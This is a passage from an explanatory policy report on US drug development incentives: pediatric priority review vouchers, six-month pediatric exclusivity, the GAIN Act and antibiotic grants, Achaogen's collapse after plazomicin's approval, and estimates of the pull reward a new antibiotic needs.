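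That pattern makes sense if vouchers persuade companies to continue existing projects. It could also mean that the science of childhood diseases improved faster, and companies had only a few years to respond before the study ended. Andrew Robertson of the drug company Sanofi told Brennan in 2017 that many of the pediatric drugs that won vouchers were already in development when Congress passed the law.

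Later sales figures suggest that many voucher winners did not need the money. Ian Liu and colleagues studied 36 drugs that earned pediatric vouchers from 2017 to 2023 (Craven 2024, *Study*). The 19 with data for a third year on the market averaged $850 million in worldwide revenue that year. The median price of treatment was $788,705 a year. As with the best-selling orphan drugs, this sample includes only successes, and a few very large sellers can raise the average. Liu would restrict vouchers to diseases so rare that a company could not earn a reasonable return from sales.

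GAO's 2020 review based its finding of little or no effect on very few studies. Of 77 relevant articles, only four analyzed data on drug development, and one of those concluded that it was too early to tell. The seven companies that told GAO that vouchers mattered had all earned, bought or used one. Six called the voucher one factor among several, and one called it pivotal.

### What supporters reply

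Ridley told the BMJ in 2014 that critics were judging the program too early because drug development takes seven years or more. This was a fair answer then, and it still applies to counts of approved drugs. It is less convincing against studies that count new trials, because a company responding to an incentive can start a trial long before it wins approval.

A better defense of the voucher program is that the sample is small. With 14 tropical disease vouchers in 17 years, the program's effect would be hard to detect in trial counts even if it had rescued three or four drugs. Moxidectin and perhaps bedaquiline could be such drugs. Ridley himself now writes in *Experience with an Innovation Incentive* that $100 million helps to motivate late-stage development but is not enough for risky early research.

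Supporters can also defend paying for old drugs because registration gives American patients legal access and puts the evidence through an independent review. One company warned GAO that if only drugs approved first in the United States could earn vouchers, companies would delay selling them in the countries that need them most. These are good reasons to pay something for registration, but not to pay $100 million or more for work that may cost a small fraction of that. A grant for the application would probably achieve the same thing.

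Patient groups such as NORD (2024) remain convinced that the pediatric program stimulates drug development. But Goh and colleagues want Congress to repeal the tropical program, or at least exclude drugs long used abroad.

When Congress renewed the pediatric program in February 2026, it ordered GAO to study whether the vouchers have been effective in developing treatments. GAO has five years to report, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. The program expires in September 2029, so Congress may have to decide on the next renewal before it sees the results.

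## Extra exclusivity for testing drugs in children

Most medicines that children take were developed for adults. Pediatric vouchers reward new drugs for rare childhood diseases, so they do little for these medicines. Historically, only about a quarter of drugs on the US market had enough data on children for the FDA to approve instructions for giving them to children, according to Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*. Doctors prescribed many of the others to children with little evidence on the right dose or whether the drug worked. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to supply more data but did not require new studies, and companies carried out very few.

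In 1997, Congress began offering companies six more months of protection from competition for completing the pediatric studies the FDA asks for.

### How a company earns the six months

The FDA issues a written request for a study, either in response to a company's proposal or on its own initiative. The request specifies the disease, the number of trials, their design and how many children they must include. The company may decline. By August 2010 the FDA had received 610 proposals, issued 394 requests and granted the extension for 173 drugs, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*.

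The six months extend the drug's existing patents and exclusivity, and they cover every use of the drug, including adult uses. The company gets them even if the trials show the drug does not work in children. James Love's group, KEI (2023), calls this unusual. It is a pull incentive that rewards a set of completed studies accepted by the FDA rather than a new drug.

It makes sense to grant the six months of exclusivity whether or not the results are favorable, because companies would otherwise avoid the trials most likely to show that a drug children already take is useless or harmful. Companies still run some risk, as Li and colleagues point out, because a trial in children may uncover a danger that hurts sales to adults.

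### One trial, two drugs

Li and colleagues estimate a company's gain from its annual sales. Half a year's sales count, less 10% for discounts to insurers. Half of what remains goes on production and selling, and 30% of the profit goes in tax. If *S* is annual sales and *C* is the cost of the trials, which the company can deduct from its taxable income, the net return is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × *S* − 0.7*C*.

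Suppose two companies each run a $20 million trial.

| | Drug selling $100 million a year | Drug selling $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in six months | $50 million | $1,500 million |
| Gain after discounts, costs and tax | $15.75 million | $472.5 million |
| Cost of the trial after tax | $14 million | $14 million |
| Net return | $1.75 million | $458.5 million |

The smaller drug barely breaks even, and it loses money if the company has to wait for the gain. At a discount rate of 8%, $15.75 million received three years after the trial is worth only $12.5 million.

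The formula also overstates the company's gain, because it assumes that the company would otherwise lose all its sales as soon as generics arrived. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, assume that generics take 55% of a brand's sales in their first six months. With that assumption and no discounting, the company loses about $5 million on the smaller drug but still gains $246 million on the larger one.

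If generics would have taken those 55% of sales at half the price, the six-month delay costs patients and insurers about $370 million for the larger drug and $12 million for the smaller one. The two trials cost the same, and the smaller drug's trial may be more useful to children. The extension produces evidence about drugs already in use, but adult sales determine how much the public pays for it.

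### Returns on real drugs

Li and colleagues measured the returns on nine drugs, each from a different area of medicine, whose makers submitted pediatric data between 2002 and 2004. They estimated the cost of each trial from databases of trial contracts. They did not name the drugs.

| Condition studied | Trial cost after tax | Net return | Result for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9 million | $507.9 million | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
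| Depression and anxiety | $34.7 million | $242.4 million | No benefit shown; warning about suicidal behavior |
| Brittle bone disease | $7.7 million | $207.8 million | No change in pain or fractures |
| Asthma and allergy | $14.3 million | $178.2 million | No concerns about growth |
| Type 2 diabetes | $6.2 million | $134.3 million | Too little data to recommend use |
| Tumors that resist treatment | $3.7 million | $119.1 million | Unchanged |
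| Attention deficit disorder | $30.1 million | $69.6 million | Higher doses add no benefit in teenagers |
| High blood pressure | $10.4 million | $40.9 million | New dosing |
| Bacterial infection | $13.2 million | −$8.9 million | Approved for infants |

The antibiotic's trials cost nearly twice as much as the reflux drug's and also led to approval, but its maker lost money. The cancer drug's maker earned $119 million for a single trial that did not change the drug's label.

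The median return of $134 million makes the program look more generous than it usually was, because the nine drugs in the study sold unusually well. Five of them sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of all 59 drugs that companies submitted in those years. The median drug among the 59 sold $181 million. At the median trial cost of $12.3 million, the same formula gives that drug a return of about $20 million before discounting. The study also left out some costs, such as making a liquid version for small children, so some companies probably did little better than break even.

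*The economic returns of pediatric clinical trials of antihypertensive drugs* found higher returns for nine blood pressure drugs, of 17 times the cost of the trials, ranging from 4 to almost 65 times.

A larger study by Sinha and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine covers 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan 2018) reports that companies spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials with 20,240 children. The median net return was $176 million, and the median ratio of return to cost was 6.8. The middle half of the drugs with financial data returned between $47 million and $404 million. The study includes only drugs whose makers chose to run the trials, so it leaves out those for which the extension was worth too little.

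For the four cancer drugs in the Sarpatwari study, companies spent an average of $39 million per drug on trials and took in an average of $309 million in extra revenue, before costs and tax. The extra revenue ranged from $42 million for eribulin to $741 million for ruxolitinib. Only one of the four, dasatinib, won approval for children. A nonprofit network supported by the National Cancer Institute ran nine of the twelve trials, so the companies were rewarded for work that relied partly on public infrastructure.

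### Which drugs companies chose to test

Olson and Yin (2018), in *Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy*, tested whether companies studied the drugs that matter most to children. (Nina Yin is not the Yin who studied the Orphan Drug Act.) A drug's total sales mostly reflect use by adults and have little to do with how common the disease is among children, so Olson and Yin could separate the effect of sales from the effect of medical importance to children. Companies were more likely to study drugs with large sales, but there was little evidence that a drug's medical importance to children made any difference.

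The FDA could correct for this through its written requests. But an earlier version of the paper, *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, reports that the agency was also more likely to issue requests for drugs with high revenue, including revenue from adults. The paper measured a drug's importance by the number of children with the disease, which is a rough measure because a drug for a rare but fatal illness may matter more than one for a common rash.

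A drug can sell well to adults even when few children need it, as Glucophage and Vasotec show. In 2000, American doctors wrote 24 million prescriptions for Glucophage, a diabetes drug, 133,000 of them for children. Pediatricians wrote 70,000 of the 11 million prescriptions for Vasotec, a blood pressure drug. Pediatric studies earned the two makers an estimated $1 billion in extra revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures in *Pediatric Exclusivity Provision of 1997* (2017).

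Companies also favored older drugs, especially those with patents due to expire within five years. The extra six months come at the end of a drug's protection, so they are worth more when that end is near. For the $3 billion drug, a gain of $472.5 million ten years away is worth about $219 million today. A company that waits also learns whether the drug still sells well enough to justify the trial. Meanwhile, doctors keep giving newer drugs to children without data from such trials.

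### What doctors learned

By May 2008, companies had run more than 300 studies under the program, and these led to 148 label changes, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. The program had no control group, but companies had done almost nothing when the FDA merely encouraged pediatric studies, so they probably would not have run most of these without the extra exclusivity.

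The trials produced many findings that no company would have been eager to pay for. Of the 59 drugs submitted from 2002 to 2004, 20 received new label information. The trials found 12 of these ineffective in children, produced new safety information on 9 and changed the dose of 5, with some drugs in more than one group. When FDA advisers voted for a warning that certain antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in young people, most of the data they relied on came from trials run for the extension. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, 31 of the 54 drugs proved safe and effective in at least one pediatric trial.

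*Measuring the Patient Health, Societal and Economic Benefits* estimates the benefit of the research that the extension encouraged at about $360 billion, before subtracting the costs of the trials and of delaying generics. That is more than $1.4 billion for each of the 254 drugs that had earned the extension by the end of 2023, which seems high given that only about half of the trial programs extended a drug's use to more children. A smaller benefit could still justify the program, but it would not show that the public needed to pay $370 million for a $20 million trial.

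### The mandate of 2003

Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, the FDA can also require a company seeking approval for certain new drugs or new uses to study them in children. The company gets no payment for this. The FDA often approves the drug for adults first and sets a later deadline for the pediatric studies.

Companies often miss those deadlines. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. About a third of them came with pediatric requirements. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies finished 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all. More than half had their deadlines moved, by an average of 2.9 years.

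Approvals for use in children also reached labels sooner, after an average of 5.7 years, compared with 8.3 years for findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children. Only seven drugs had such negative findings, and public records contain little information about why studies ran late. But a company can expect more sales from a pediatric approval and none from a negative finding, so it has less reason to hurry a negative finding onto the label.

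Until 2026 the FDA could send a letter to a company that delayed its studies past the final deadline, but the law specifically ruled out fines. The law of February 3, 2026 that renewed the pediatric vouchers also allows penalties if a company has not pursued its studies with due diligence, as Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act* explains. The FDA must first send a letter and give the company 45 days to reply. These provisions come from the U.S. Congress's *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*. Under the House's text of that act, penalties apply only to failures at least 180 days after enactment, so any effect on completion rates will take years to appear.

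Cancer needed a separate rule because the original mandate applies only to the disease for which the company seeks approval, and children rarely get the cancers common in adults. In 2017 Congress let the FDA require pediatric studies of an adult cancer drug if its molecular target also matters in a childhood cancer, even one in a different organ.

Researchers are developing thousands of drug combinations for adults but not for children, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *President Trump Signs McCaul's Give Kids A Chance Act Into Law* (2026). The 2026 law extends this to combinations, so the FDA will be able to require tests of a new drug together with a generic that is part of standard treatment, or with another cancer drug from the same company. The rule covers applications from February 2029 onward and excludes combinations with a rival's brand-name drug.

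### How the reward and the mandate work together

Between 2002 and 2019, 768 products received pediatric label changes. The mandate accounted for 63% of them, the reward for 21% and the two together for 16%, according to *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*, which concludes that the mandate had the stronger influence. But the mandate applies automatically to many new drugs, while companies choose whether to seek the reward, so the totals do not show which would lead to more pediatric testing of the same drug.

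From September 2007 to June 2010, companies completed 122 studies that counted toward the reward, and 71 of those also counted toward the mandate. For 58% of the studies, then, a company could gain six months of protection for work that the law already required. Required studies often run late, so the reward may have persuaded some companies to finish sooner. McGonigle and colleagues' figures don't show whether it did, because they don't separate required studies that also earned the extension from those that did not.

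The reward has been more useful for drugs already on the market. The 2003 law also lets the FDA require studies of these drugs if a company declines a written request. But by March 2007 the agency had never used this power, and Senator Hillary Clinton blamed the provision's complexity, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested Government Approved*.

Neither tool does much for old drugs that have lost their patents. Their makers are not applying for anything that would trigger the mandate, and they have no protection left to extend. Many of the medicines on the WHO's essential list for children are off-patent, and only a third of the drugs on that list come in forms suited to a child's age.

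### Cheaper ways to pay for the trials

When the program came up for renewal in 2007, one proposal would have cut the extension to three months. In the example, the $3 billion drug would still have a net return of $222 million, but the smaller drug's slim gain would become a $6 million loss. Li and colleagues warn that a uniform cut would discourage studies of drugs such as the antibiotic, while the best sellers would remain very profitable to test. Congress also considered varying the length of the extension with a drug's sales, which would avoid this problem.

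Sinha and colleagues suggest a fixed award for each study, paid on completion, or direct federal funding of the trials. A taxable award of $25 million would make both trials in the example worth running, for $50 million in all. It would also cover drugs without patents, and companies would not have to wait years for their money.

But Congress would have to appropriate the funds, as it would if a cash prize replaced vouchers. The House bill authorized $25 million a year through fiscal 2028 for the existing federal program of pediatric drug studies. Sinha and colleagues found a median net return on a single drug equal to seven years of that funding.

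## Antibiotics: longer exclusivity, research grants and Achaogen's bankruptcy

The pediatric extension pays well because companies can use it on drugs that adults already buy in large quantities. In 2012 Congress offered a much longer extension, five years, for new antibiotics. But most new antibiotics sell too little for five more years without generic competition to be worth much. Federal agencies also gave antibiotic developers hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. One of those developers, Achaogen, won approval for its drug plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy within ten months.

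### Why hospitals buy so little of a new antibiotic

Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly and for short courses, which limits sales, and the way hospitals are paid reduces sales further. Medicare pays a hospital one lump sum for everything a patient needs during a stay, and the hospital buys the antibiotic out of that sum. Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth report in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* that plazomicin cost $945 a day in 2019, while colistin, an old last-resort antibiotic, cost $56. Five days of plazomicin cost the hospital about $4,400 more than five days of colistin. Medicare could add a payment for a new drug, but at the time this covered at most half the drug's cost.

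Doctors still use colistin, an older antibiotic that often damages the kidneys, where newer drugs would work better. Cornelius Clancy and Hong Nguyen of the University of Pittsburgh studied three new drugs for CRE, gut bacteria that resist carbapenems, which are among the most powerful antibiotics. From February 2018 through January 2019, US hospitals used the three drugs in only 23% of CRE infections, and in 35% of the cases where they should have been the first choice. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* gives their combined sales as $101 million, including $92.7 million for ceftazidime-avibactam.

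Factors other than price also limited hospitals' use of new antibiotics. Companies usually run trials to show that a new antibiotic is not much worse than an old one, which gives hospitals no evidence that it is worth the extra cost. Hospital committees take months to add a drug to their approved lists, and many laboratories had no automated test to tell whether a patient's bacteria would respond to the new drugs.

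Many of the people who benefit from a reserve antibiotic never take it. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy points out in *Economic Considerations for Implementation of an Antibiotic Pull Incentive* (2019) that surgery and chemotherapy are safer if doctors have a drug that will treat a resistant infection. But hospitals pay only for the doses they use. In *Economic Incentives for Antimicrobial Therapy Development*, Sciarretta, Opalska and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the average net present value of an antibiotic project at about minus €38 million. The figure is at least $720 million for drugs that treat the nervous system or the muscles and bones.

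### What the GAIN Act offers

Congress tried to improve these returns with the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act of 2012. The Act lets the FDA designate antibacterial and antifungal drugs for serious or life-threatening infections as "qualified infectious disease products." These infections include those caused by resistant microbes or by pathogens on an FDA list, according to the legal definition quoted in *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers*. The drug doesn't have to attack microbes in a new way, and *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* notes that it doesn't have to offer any added benefit over existing treatments.

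A designated drug gets priority review and can have more frequent contact with the FDA during development. On approval, it gets five years of regulatory exclusivity on top of any it already has. A drug with a new active ingredient already gets five, so its total is ten. Like other exclusivity, the added years run alongside the drug's patents, so a drug that reaches the market with ten or more years of patent life gains nothing from them, according to *The future of antibiotics*.

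### What five distant years are worth

Suppose a new antibiotic has sales of $50 million a year, and its maker keeps 60% of that, or $30 million, after production and selling costs. Without protection, the maker would lose all $30 million to generics. At an 11% discount rate, the extra exclusivity is worth the following on the day of approval.

| Patent life left at approval | Years of protection the Act adds | Value at approval |
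|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (years 6 to 10) | $66 million |
| 8 years | 2 (years 9 and 10) | $22 million |
| 10 years or more | 0 | $0 |

The same five years would be worth almost $4 billion to the maker of a drug that sells $3 billion a year. When a company is deciding whether to start a project, the $66 million is worth only about $2.3 million if approval is ten years away and the chance of success is one in ten. Priority review brings sales forward by about four months, which is worth at most $10 million at approval.

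A profit of 60% is also optimistic for a drug with sales this small. An analyst quoted in BioWorld's *A decade of incentives to promote antibiotic development* said that all but two of the antibiotics launched in the United States over ten years sold less than $150 million a year, barely enough to cover the cost of keeping them on the market. Longer exclusivity adds nothing if a drug earns no profit. It also doesn't keep out the most important competitors, which are other new antibiotics with different ingredients and decades-old generics such as colistin.

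### Which drugs qualified and how new they were

Atillasoy, Elmansy and Gourlias (2023), in *A Decade in Review*, counted 25 antibiotics and antifungals that the FDA approved from 2013 through 2022. Twenty had the GAIN designation (9 of 13 in the first five years and 11 of 12 in the next five). Nine of the 20 treat infections of the urinary or genital tract, and only one treats infections that spread through the body. They concluded that the designation was moderately effective in reviving interest in antibiotics.

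The count alone does not support that conclusion. The study did not compare these years with the years before the Act, or antibiotics with drugs that could not qualify. Almost any company with an eligible drug would ask for the designation, since it costs little and might help. Plazomicin entered human trials in 2009, before the Act, and finished phase II in 2012, but did not receive its designation until December 2014. The Act may have encouraged Achaogen to continue developing the drug, but it can't explain why the company started.

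A drug can also qualify after another country has approved it. *Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that China approved contezolid in June 2021 and that the FDA gave it the designation in September 2023 for severe diabetic foot infections. Contezolid belongs to a class of antibiotics that American doctors have used since 2000. Its maker may still need new trials for the American use, so this case differs from the vouchers for miltefosine and benznidazole.

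Few of the new drugs for CRE worked in a fundamentally new way. Achaogen made plazomicin by modifying sisomicin, an antibiotic from the 1970s, so that common resistance enzymes could not disable it. Ceftazidime-avibactam and meropenem-vaborbactam each combine an older antibiotic with a compound that blocks an enzyme bacteria use to destroy it. Such changes can save patients whose infections resist the older drugs. But Brad Spellberg, a physician in Los Angeles, and his colleagues argue that many of the drugs developed with public incentives are redundant because they treat the same few bacteria.

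By late 2019 the FDA had approved five new drugs for CRE in four years, yet CRE remained on the list of qualifying pathogens, which the agency had not updated since 2012. Spellberg's group wanted an expert board to keep the list current and to limit public incentives to drugs for infections that doctors cannot treat. This would also help the companies, because redundant drugs take sales from each other. Clancy and Nguyen estimated that the US market for new CRE drugs would be about $289 million a year, which they thought too small to support several of them.

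### Grants from BARDA and CARB-X

Most public support for antibiotics has been push funding. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that pays for medicines against biological threats and other health emergencies, funds antibiotics from phase I trials through approval. Its budget for this work was $660 million from fiscal 2015 through 2018. CARB-X, a partnership that BARDA and the British charity Wellcome helped to fund, supports earlier work, from developing promising compounds into drug candidates through the end of phase I. Its budget for 2016 through 2021 was $550 million. The two budgets overlap because BARDA contributed $55 million a year to CARB-X.

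These grants address problems that the GAIN Act barely touches. They arrive while a company is spending money rather than a decade later, even a startup without profits can use them in full, and the company doesn't have to give up shares. Since the funders choose projects individually, they could reject redundant drugs, although Spellberg's criticism suggests that public funders did this too rarely.

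BARDA's grants contributed to the FDA's approval of meropenem-vaborbactam, plazomicin and eravacycline in 2017 and 2018, and of gepotidacin, the first of a new chemical class, in March 2025. Approvals are a poor measure of CARB-X because its projects still need years of trials, paid for by others, after its support ends.

The antibiotics approved in 2017 and 2018 did badly on the market. Melinta, which sold meropenem-vaborbactam, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019. Tetraphase, the developer of eravacycline, sold itself in 2020 for $43 million up front. Gepotidacin belongs to GSK, a large company that can cover a slow launch with profits from other products.

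### Achaogen's road to approval

Achaogen began in 2004 with $15.7 million from venture capital investors. Wells and colleagues traced its finances through its Securities and Exchange Commission filings. Over 15 years it raised $770 million, of which 26% (about $200 million) came from public grants, 3% from charities and 71% from investors. US agencies contributed $106 million from 2006 through 2013, and a BARDA grant for phase III added $96 million between 2014 and 2018.

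Public money mattered most in the early trials, and investors paid for most of what came later. When Achaogen sold shares to the public in 2014, it hoped to treat severe CRE infections, including pneumonia and bloodstream infections. One analyst forecast US sales of $63 million, assuming a price of $1,300 a day.

In the larger of Achaogen's two phase III trials, 609 patients with complicated urinary tract infections received either plazomicin or meropenem, an established carbapenem. CIDRAP's *Plazomicin for tough infections* reports that 81.7% of the plazomicin patients in the main analysis were cured about two weeks after starting treatment, compared with 70.1% of the meropenem patients. The trial showed that plazomicin worked, but most of these patients already had other treatments available.

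The second trial compared plazomicin with colistin in patients with CRE bloodstream infections or pneumonia, for whom a new drug mattered most. Achaogen screened about 2,000 patients but could enroll only 39, and stopped the trial early. Of the 37 with confirmed CRE, 4 of 17 on plazomicin died or had serious complications, compared with 10 of 20 on colistin. The apparent benefit is large, but by a standard statistical test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two drugs were equally good.

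In May 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 0 in favor of plazomicin for urinary tract infections and 11 to 4 against it for bloodstream infections, according to FDAnews' *Achaogen Drug Gets Split Decision on Safety and Effectiveness for UTIs*. One adviser who had expected to vote yes on bloodstream infections told The Hospitalist that he voted no because of the small number of patients. In June the FDA followed the advisers' recommendations and approved plazomicin only for complicated urinary tract infections in adults with few or no other options. Achaogen's shares fell 20% on the news (BioCentury's *FDA approves plazomicin for cUTI, but not blood infections* (2018)).

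### The costs after approval

The approval came with ten conditions. Achaogen had to run two studies in children, study patients on dialysis, monitor resistance for five years and help establish a test to measure the drug in patients' blood. An Achaogen executive later put the cost of the required studies at $27 million, resistance monitoring at $3 million and automated laboratory testing at $5 million. The company had also committed to spend $43 million on manufacturing from 2020 through 2024.

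Achaogen also had to build a sales operation. Its general and administrative costs rose by $30 million in 2018, to $71 million. Plazomicin went on sale that July at about $4,955 a course and brought in $0.8 million by the end of the year, equivalent to about 160 courses at that price.

Achaogen started cutting staff almost as soon as sales began. In July it announced it would eliminate 80 jobs, about 28% of its workforce, to focus on the launch and two other programs (Xconomy's *Achaogen Eyes Sale in Bankruptcy Auction a Year After FDA Approval*). Later cuts to the sales force left it able to cover only 70% of the hospitals and other customers already buying the drug. The company's cash fell from $145 million at the end of 2017 to $31 million a year later.

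By then Achaogen also had a loan from Silicon Valley Bank. In December 2018 the bank became worried about repayment and tightened the terms. The new terms tied up $25 million of Achaogen's cash and let the bank seize the company's property if the business deteriorated. In February 2019 Achaogen raised $13.6 million by selling shares, enough to fund roughly one more quarter. Achaogen (2019) announced on April 15 that it had filed for bankruptcy.

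### What the drug sold for

Achaogen's advisers contacted about 200 possible buyers, according to Cassel Salpeter's *Achaogen sold the global assets to Cipla USA*. In June the company announced agreements to sell nearly everything it owned for about $16 million. It received less than this often-quoted figure from those agreements. The first deal for the Chinese rights was not completed, and a different buyer later paid $4.5 million for them (Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Achaogen Sells China Assets to Xuanzhu for $4.5 Million* (2019)).

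| Asset | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Plazomicin outside Greater China | Cipla | $4.65 million plus royalties |
| Plazomicin in Greater China | Xuanzhu | $4.5 million |
| C-Scape, an experimental oral antibiotic, and another program | Cipla | $1.2 million |
| Laboratory equipment | Heritage Global Partners | $225,000 |
| Antibody program | Unity Biotechnology | $125,000 |

These sales come to $10.7 million before royalties. Achaogen's *Form 8-K* (2019) shows that Cipla also promised at least $2.7 million in royalties through 2029. The worldwide rights to an approved antibiotic sold for about $9 million up front, less than 5% of the public grants its developer had received.

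Few patients have benefited from plazomicin since. Cipla withdrew its application for European approval because it saw no commercial prospects there. As of early 2024, American hospitals could order the drug only through specialty distributors, and neither buyer had sold it widely.

### A failed market, a weak product or a failed company?

Some critics argue that the market worked, because plazomicin had not been shown to be better than existing drugs for the patients who most needed a new drug, and hospitals were right not to pay much more for it. Plazomicin is an aminoglycoside, a class of drugs that can damage the kidneys and hearing, and doctors have to check its level in the blood. Jason Gallagher, a pharmacist at Temple University, told CIDRAP that doctors did not need new drugs for urinary infections, but he thought they might use plazomicin for CRE, where the small trial was promising.

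These weaknesses help explain why plazomicin sold less than ceftazidime-avibactam, which had reached the market three years earlier, but they don't explain why other antibiotics failed too. Meropenem-vaborbactam had only $7.9 million in sales in the year that Clancy and Nguyen studied. Wells and colleagues report that every small company that had sponsored an FDA-approved antibacterial since 2010 went bankrupt or was sold at a loss. Those drugs were probably not all bad.

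Achaogen also made its own position worse. It borrowed on terms that gave the bank control when sales disappointed, and it cut the sales force that a new hospital drug needs. It relied on forecasts of a much higher price and much wider approval than it got. A large drug company could have paid for several slow years out of other profits. But more time would have helped only if sales could eventually cover the drug's running costs, which was doubtful.

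By one estimate, a company needs $350 million in revenue over ten years to cover a new antibiotic's costs after approval, with nothing left for its investors. That is $35 million a year, or about 7,000 courses of plazomicin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated about 9,000 CRE infections a year in the United States, while Achaogen's own figure was "under 100,000". By the CDC's estimate, doctors would have had to give plazomicin to more than three-quarters of all CRE patients, though the FDA had not approved it for the infections most of them had.

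The best evidence for the market explanation is that Cipla did not think the drug was worth selling in Europe, even though it had paid less than $5 million for rights that covered Europe and most of the world. Cipla also had none of Achaogen's debts or research costs to recover. Achaogen's financing probably determined when it failed, and the narrow approval made failure more likely, but a stronger company with the same drug would probably have lost money too.

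### Support that stops at approval

More research grants would not have solved this. Grants reduce *C* in the investment condition, *pR* − *C* > 0, but even if *C* is zero, the condition fails when *R* is negative. *R* is negative when running costs after approval are higher than sales, and the company then does better not to sell the drug. Public money can therefore fund an antibiotic through its trials without making it available to patients.

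Push funding may still have produced additional research. Investors put $550 million into Achaogen, and some might not have invested without the grants. But they also expected plazomicin to make money, and its failure made it harder for other antibiotic companies to raise funds. The analyst quoted by BioWorld said grants and regulatory incentives had drawn investors into the field, and that most had since lost interest.

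A single payment on approval would have kept Achaogen in business for longer. Wells and colleagues doubt that such a payment would be enough, because a small company may need up to ten years to establish a new antibiotic. A company that has already received the money also has no financial reason to keep supplying a drug at a loss, just as voucher winners had no duty to supply theirs. Annual payments that depend on continued supply but not on sales, such as the subscriptions Britain has tried, would give the company a reason to keep supplying the drug.

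## How large a reward a new antibiotic needs

A yearly payment that covered running costs might have kept Achaogen's plazomicin on the market, but it wouldn't persuade investors to fund ten years of research. The reward also has to repay the research, including research on drugs that fail. Estimates of the necessary reward range from about $1 billion to almost $9 billion per antibiotic, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

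### From a shortfall to a reward

A project's expected net present value is *pR* − *C* from the investment condition, with each cost and revenue weighted by its chance of occurring and discounted to today's money. If this value is negative, the amount below zero is the shortfall, the least help a company needs to go ahead.

A reward on approval has to be far larger than the shortfall, because the company waits years for it and usually never gets it. Suppose approval is *t* years away and has a probability of *p*. Let *r* be the company's cost of capital, the yearly return its investors expect. Each dollar of reward is then worth only *p* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, so the company needs

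reward = shortfall × (1 + *r*)^*t* ÷ *p*.

A hypothetical antibiotic has a shortfall of $40 million, a 5% chance of success, ten years to approval and a 10% cost of capital. At 10% a year, $40 million grows to $104 million over the ten years. Dividing that by the 5% chance of success gives a reward of about $2.1 billion, or $52 for every dollar of shortfall.

| Change to the example | Reward needed |
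|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion |
| Chance of success doubles to 10% | $1.0 billion |
| Approval takes 12 years | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of capital falls to 8% | $1.7 billion |
| Company gets a $10 million grant at the start | $1.6 billion |
| Company wants $100 million in expected profit, not just to break even | $7.3 billion |

All but the last two rows of the table hold the shortfall at $40 million, though in practice it would change with the other inputs. For example, a drug that is more likely to succeed has higher expected sales, but the company is also more likely to have to pay for the later trials.

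The $10 million grant cuts the reward by about $520 million because the company gets the grant at once and for certain. The company should be indifferent between $1 of grant and a one-in-twenty chance of about $52 in ten years. That reward has an expected cost to the government of $2.59 in ten years. If the government can borrow at 3%, it needs $1.93 today to cover that, nearly twice the cost of the grant. The reward is the better buy only if it leads companies to choose better projects, which is Kremer's reason for preferring pull incentives in applied research.

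Grants for late trials reduce the required reward by much less. If a drug is two years from approval and has a 60% chance of success, each dollar of grant reduces it by about $2.

The reward needed also depends on when the company is paid. A payment of $2.1 billion on the day of approval is worth the same to this company as $338 million at the end of each of the next ten years, which adds up to $3.4 billion. Subscription totals are therefore larger than single payments of the same value.

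### Outterson's $3.1 billion and $4.2 billion

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines* (Outterson 2021). Kevin Outterson is a law professor at Boston University and runs CARB-X, a partnership that funds early antibiotic research. His model starts when chemists begin turning a compound with some antibacterial activity into a drug candidate, and ends 26 years later when generics arrive. It assigns each phase of research a cost, a duration and a chance of success. After approval, it adds revenue from sales and subtracts the cost of keeping the drug on the market.

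In a newsletter about the paper, Outterson (2021) puts the worldwide total for a fully delinked subscription, under which payments do not depend on sales, at $3.1 billion. This is his best estimate, with a range of $2.2 billion to $4.8 billion. His best estimate is $1.6 billion for a partly delinked reward, where the company gets a payment on approval and also keeps its sales revenue.

*Incentivising New Antibiotics* (Brassel, Firth and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Office of Health Economics in London, cites the same paper for a figure of $4.2 billion, with a range of $3.3 billion to $8.9 billion. The $4.2 billion pays for the whole of development, while the $3.1 billion is for an antibiotic that has already come through phase I.

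The lower figure assumes that a buyer pays $500 million for the drug before phase II. More than three-quarters of antibiotic developers are small or medium-sized companies, and many hope to sell their drug at this point. One possible buyer is the AMR Action Fund, which drug companies set up with the WHO, the European Investment Bank and Wellcome to take antibiotics through late trials.

Recovering the $500 million purchase price accounts for much of the $3.1 billion. If the drug has a 30% chance of success and is five years from approval (both invented figures), the buyer needs a reward of about $2.7 billion to recover that price at a 10% cost of capital, excluding the cost of trials. The $3.1 billion is enough to bring in new early research only if the prospect of a $500 million sale persuades small companies to do it.

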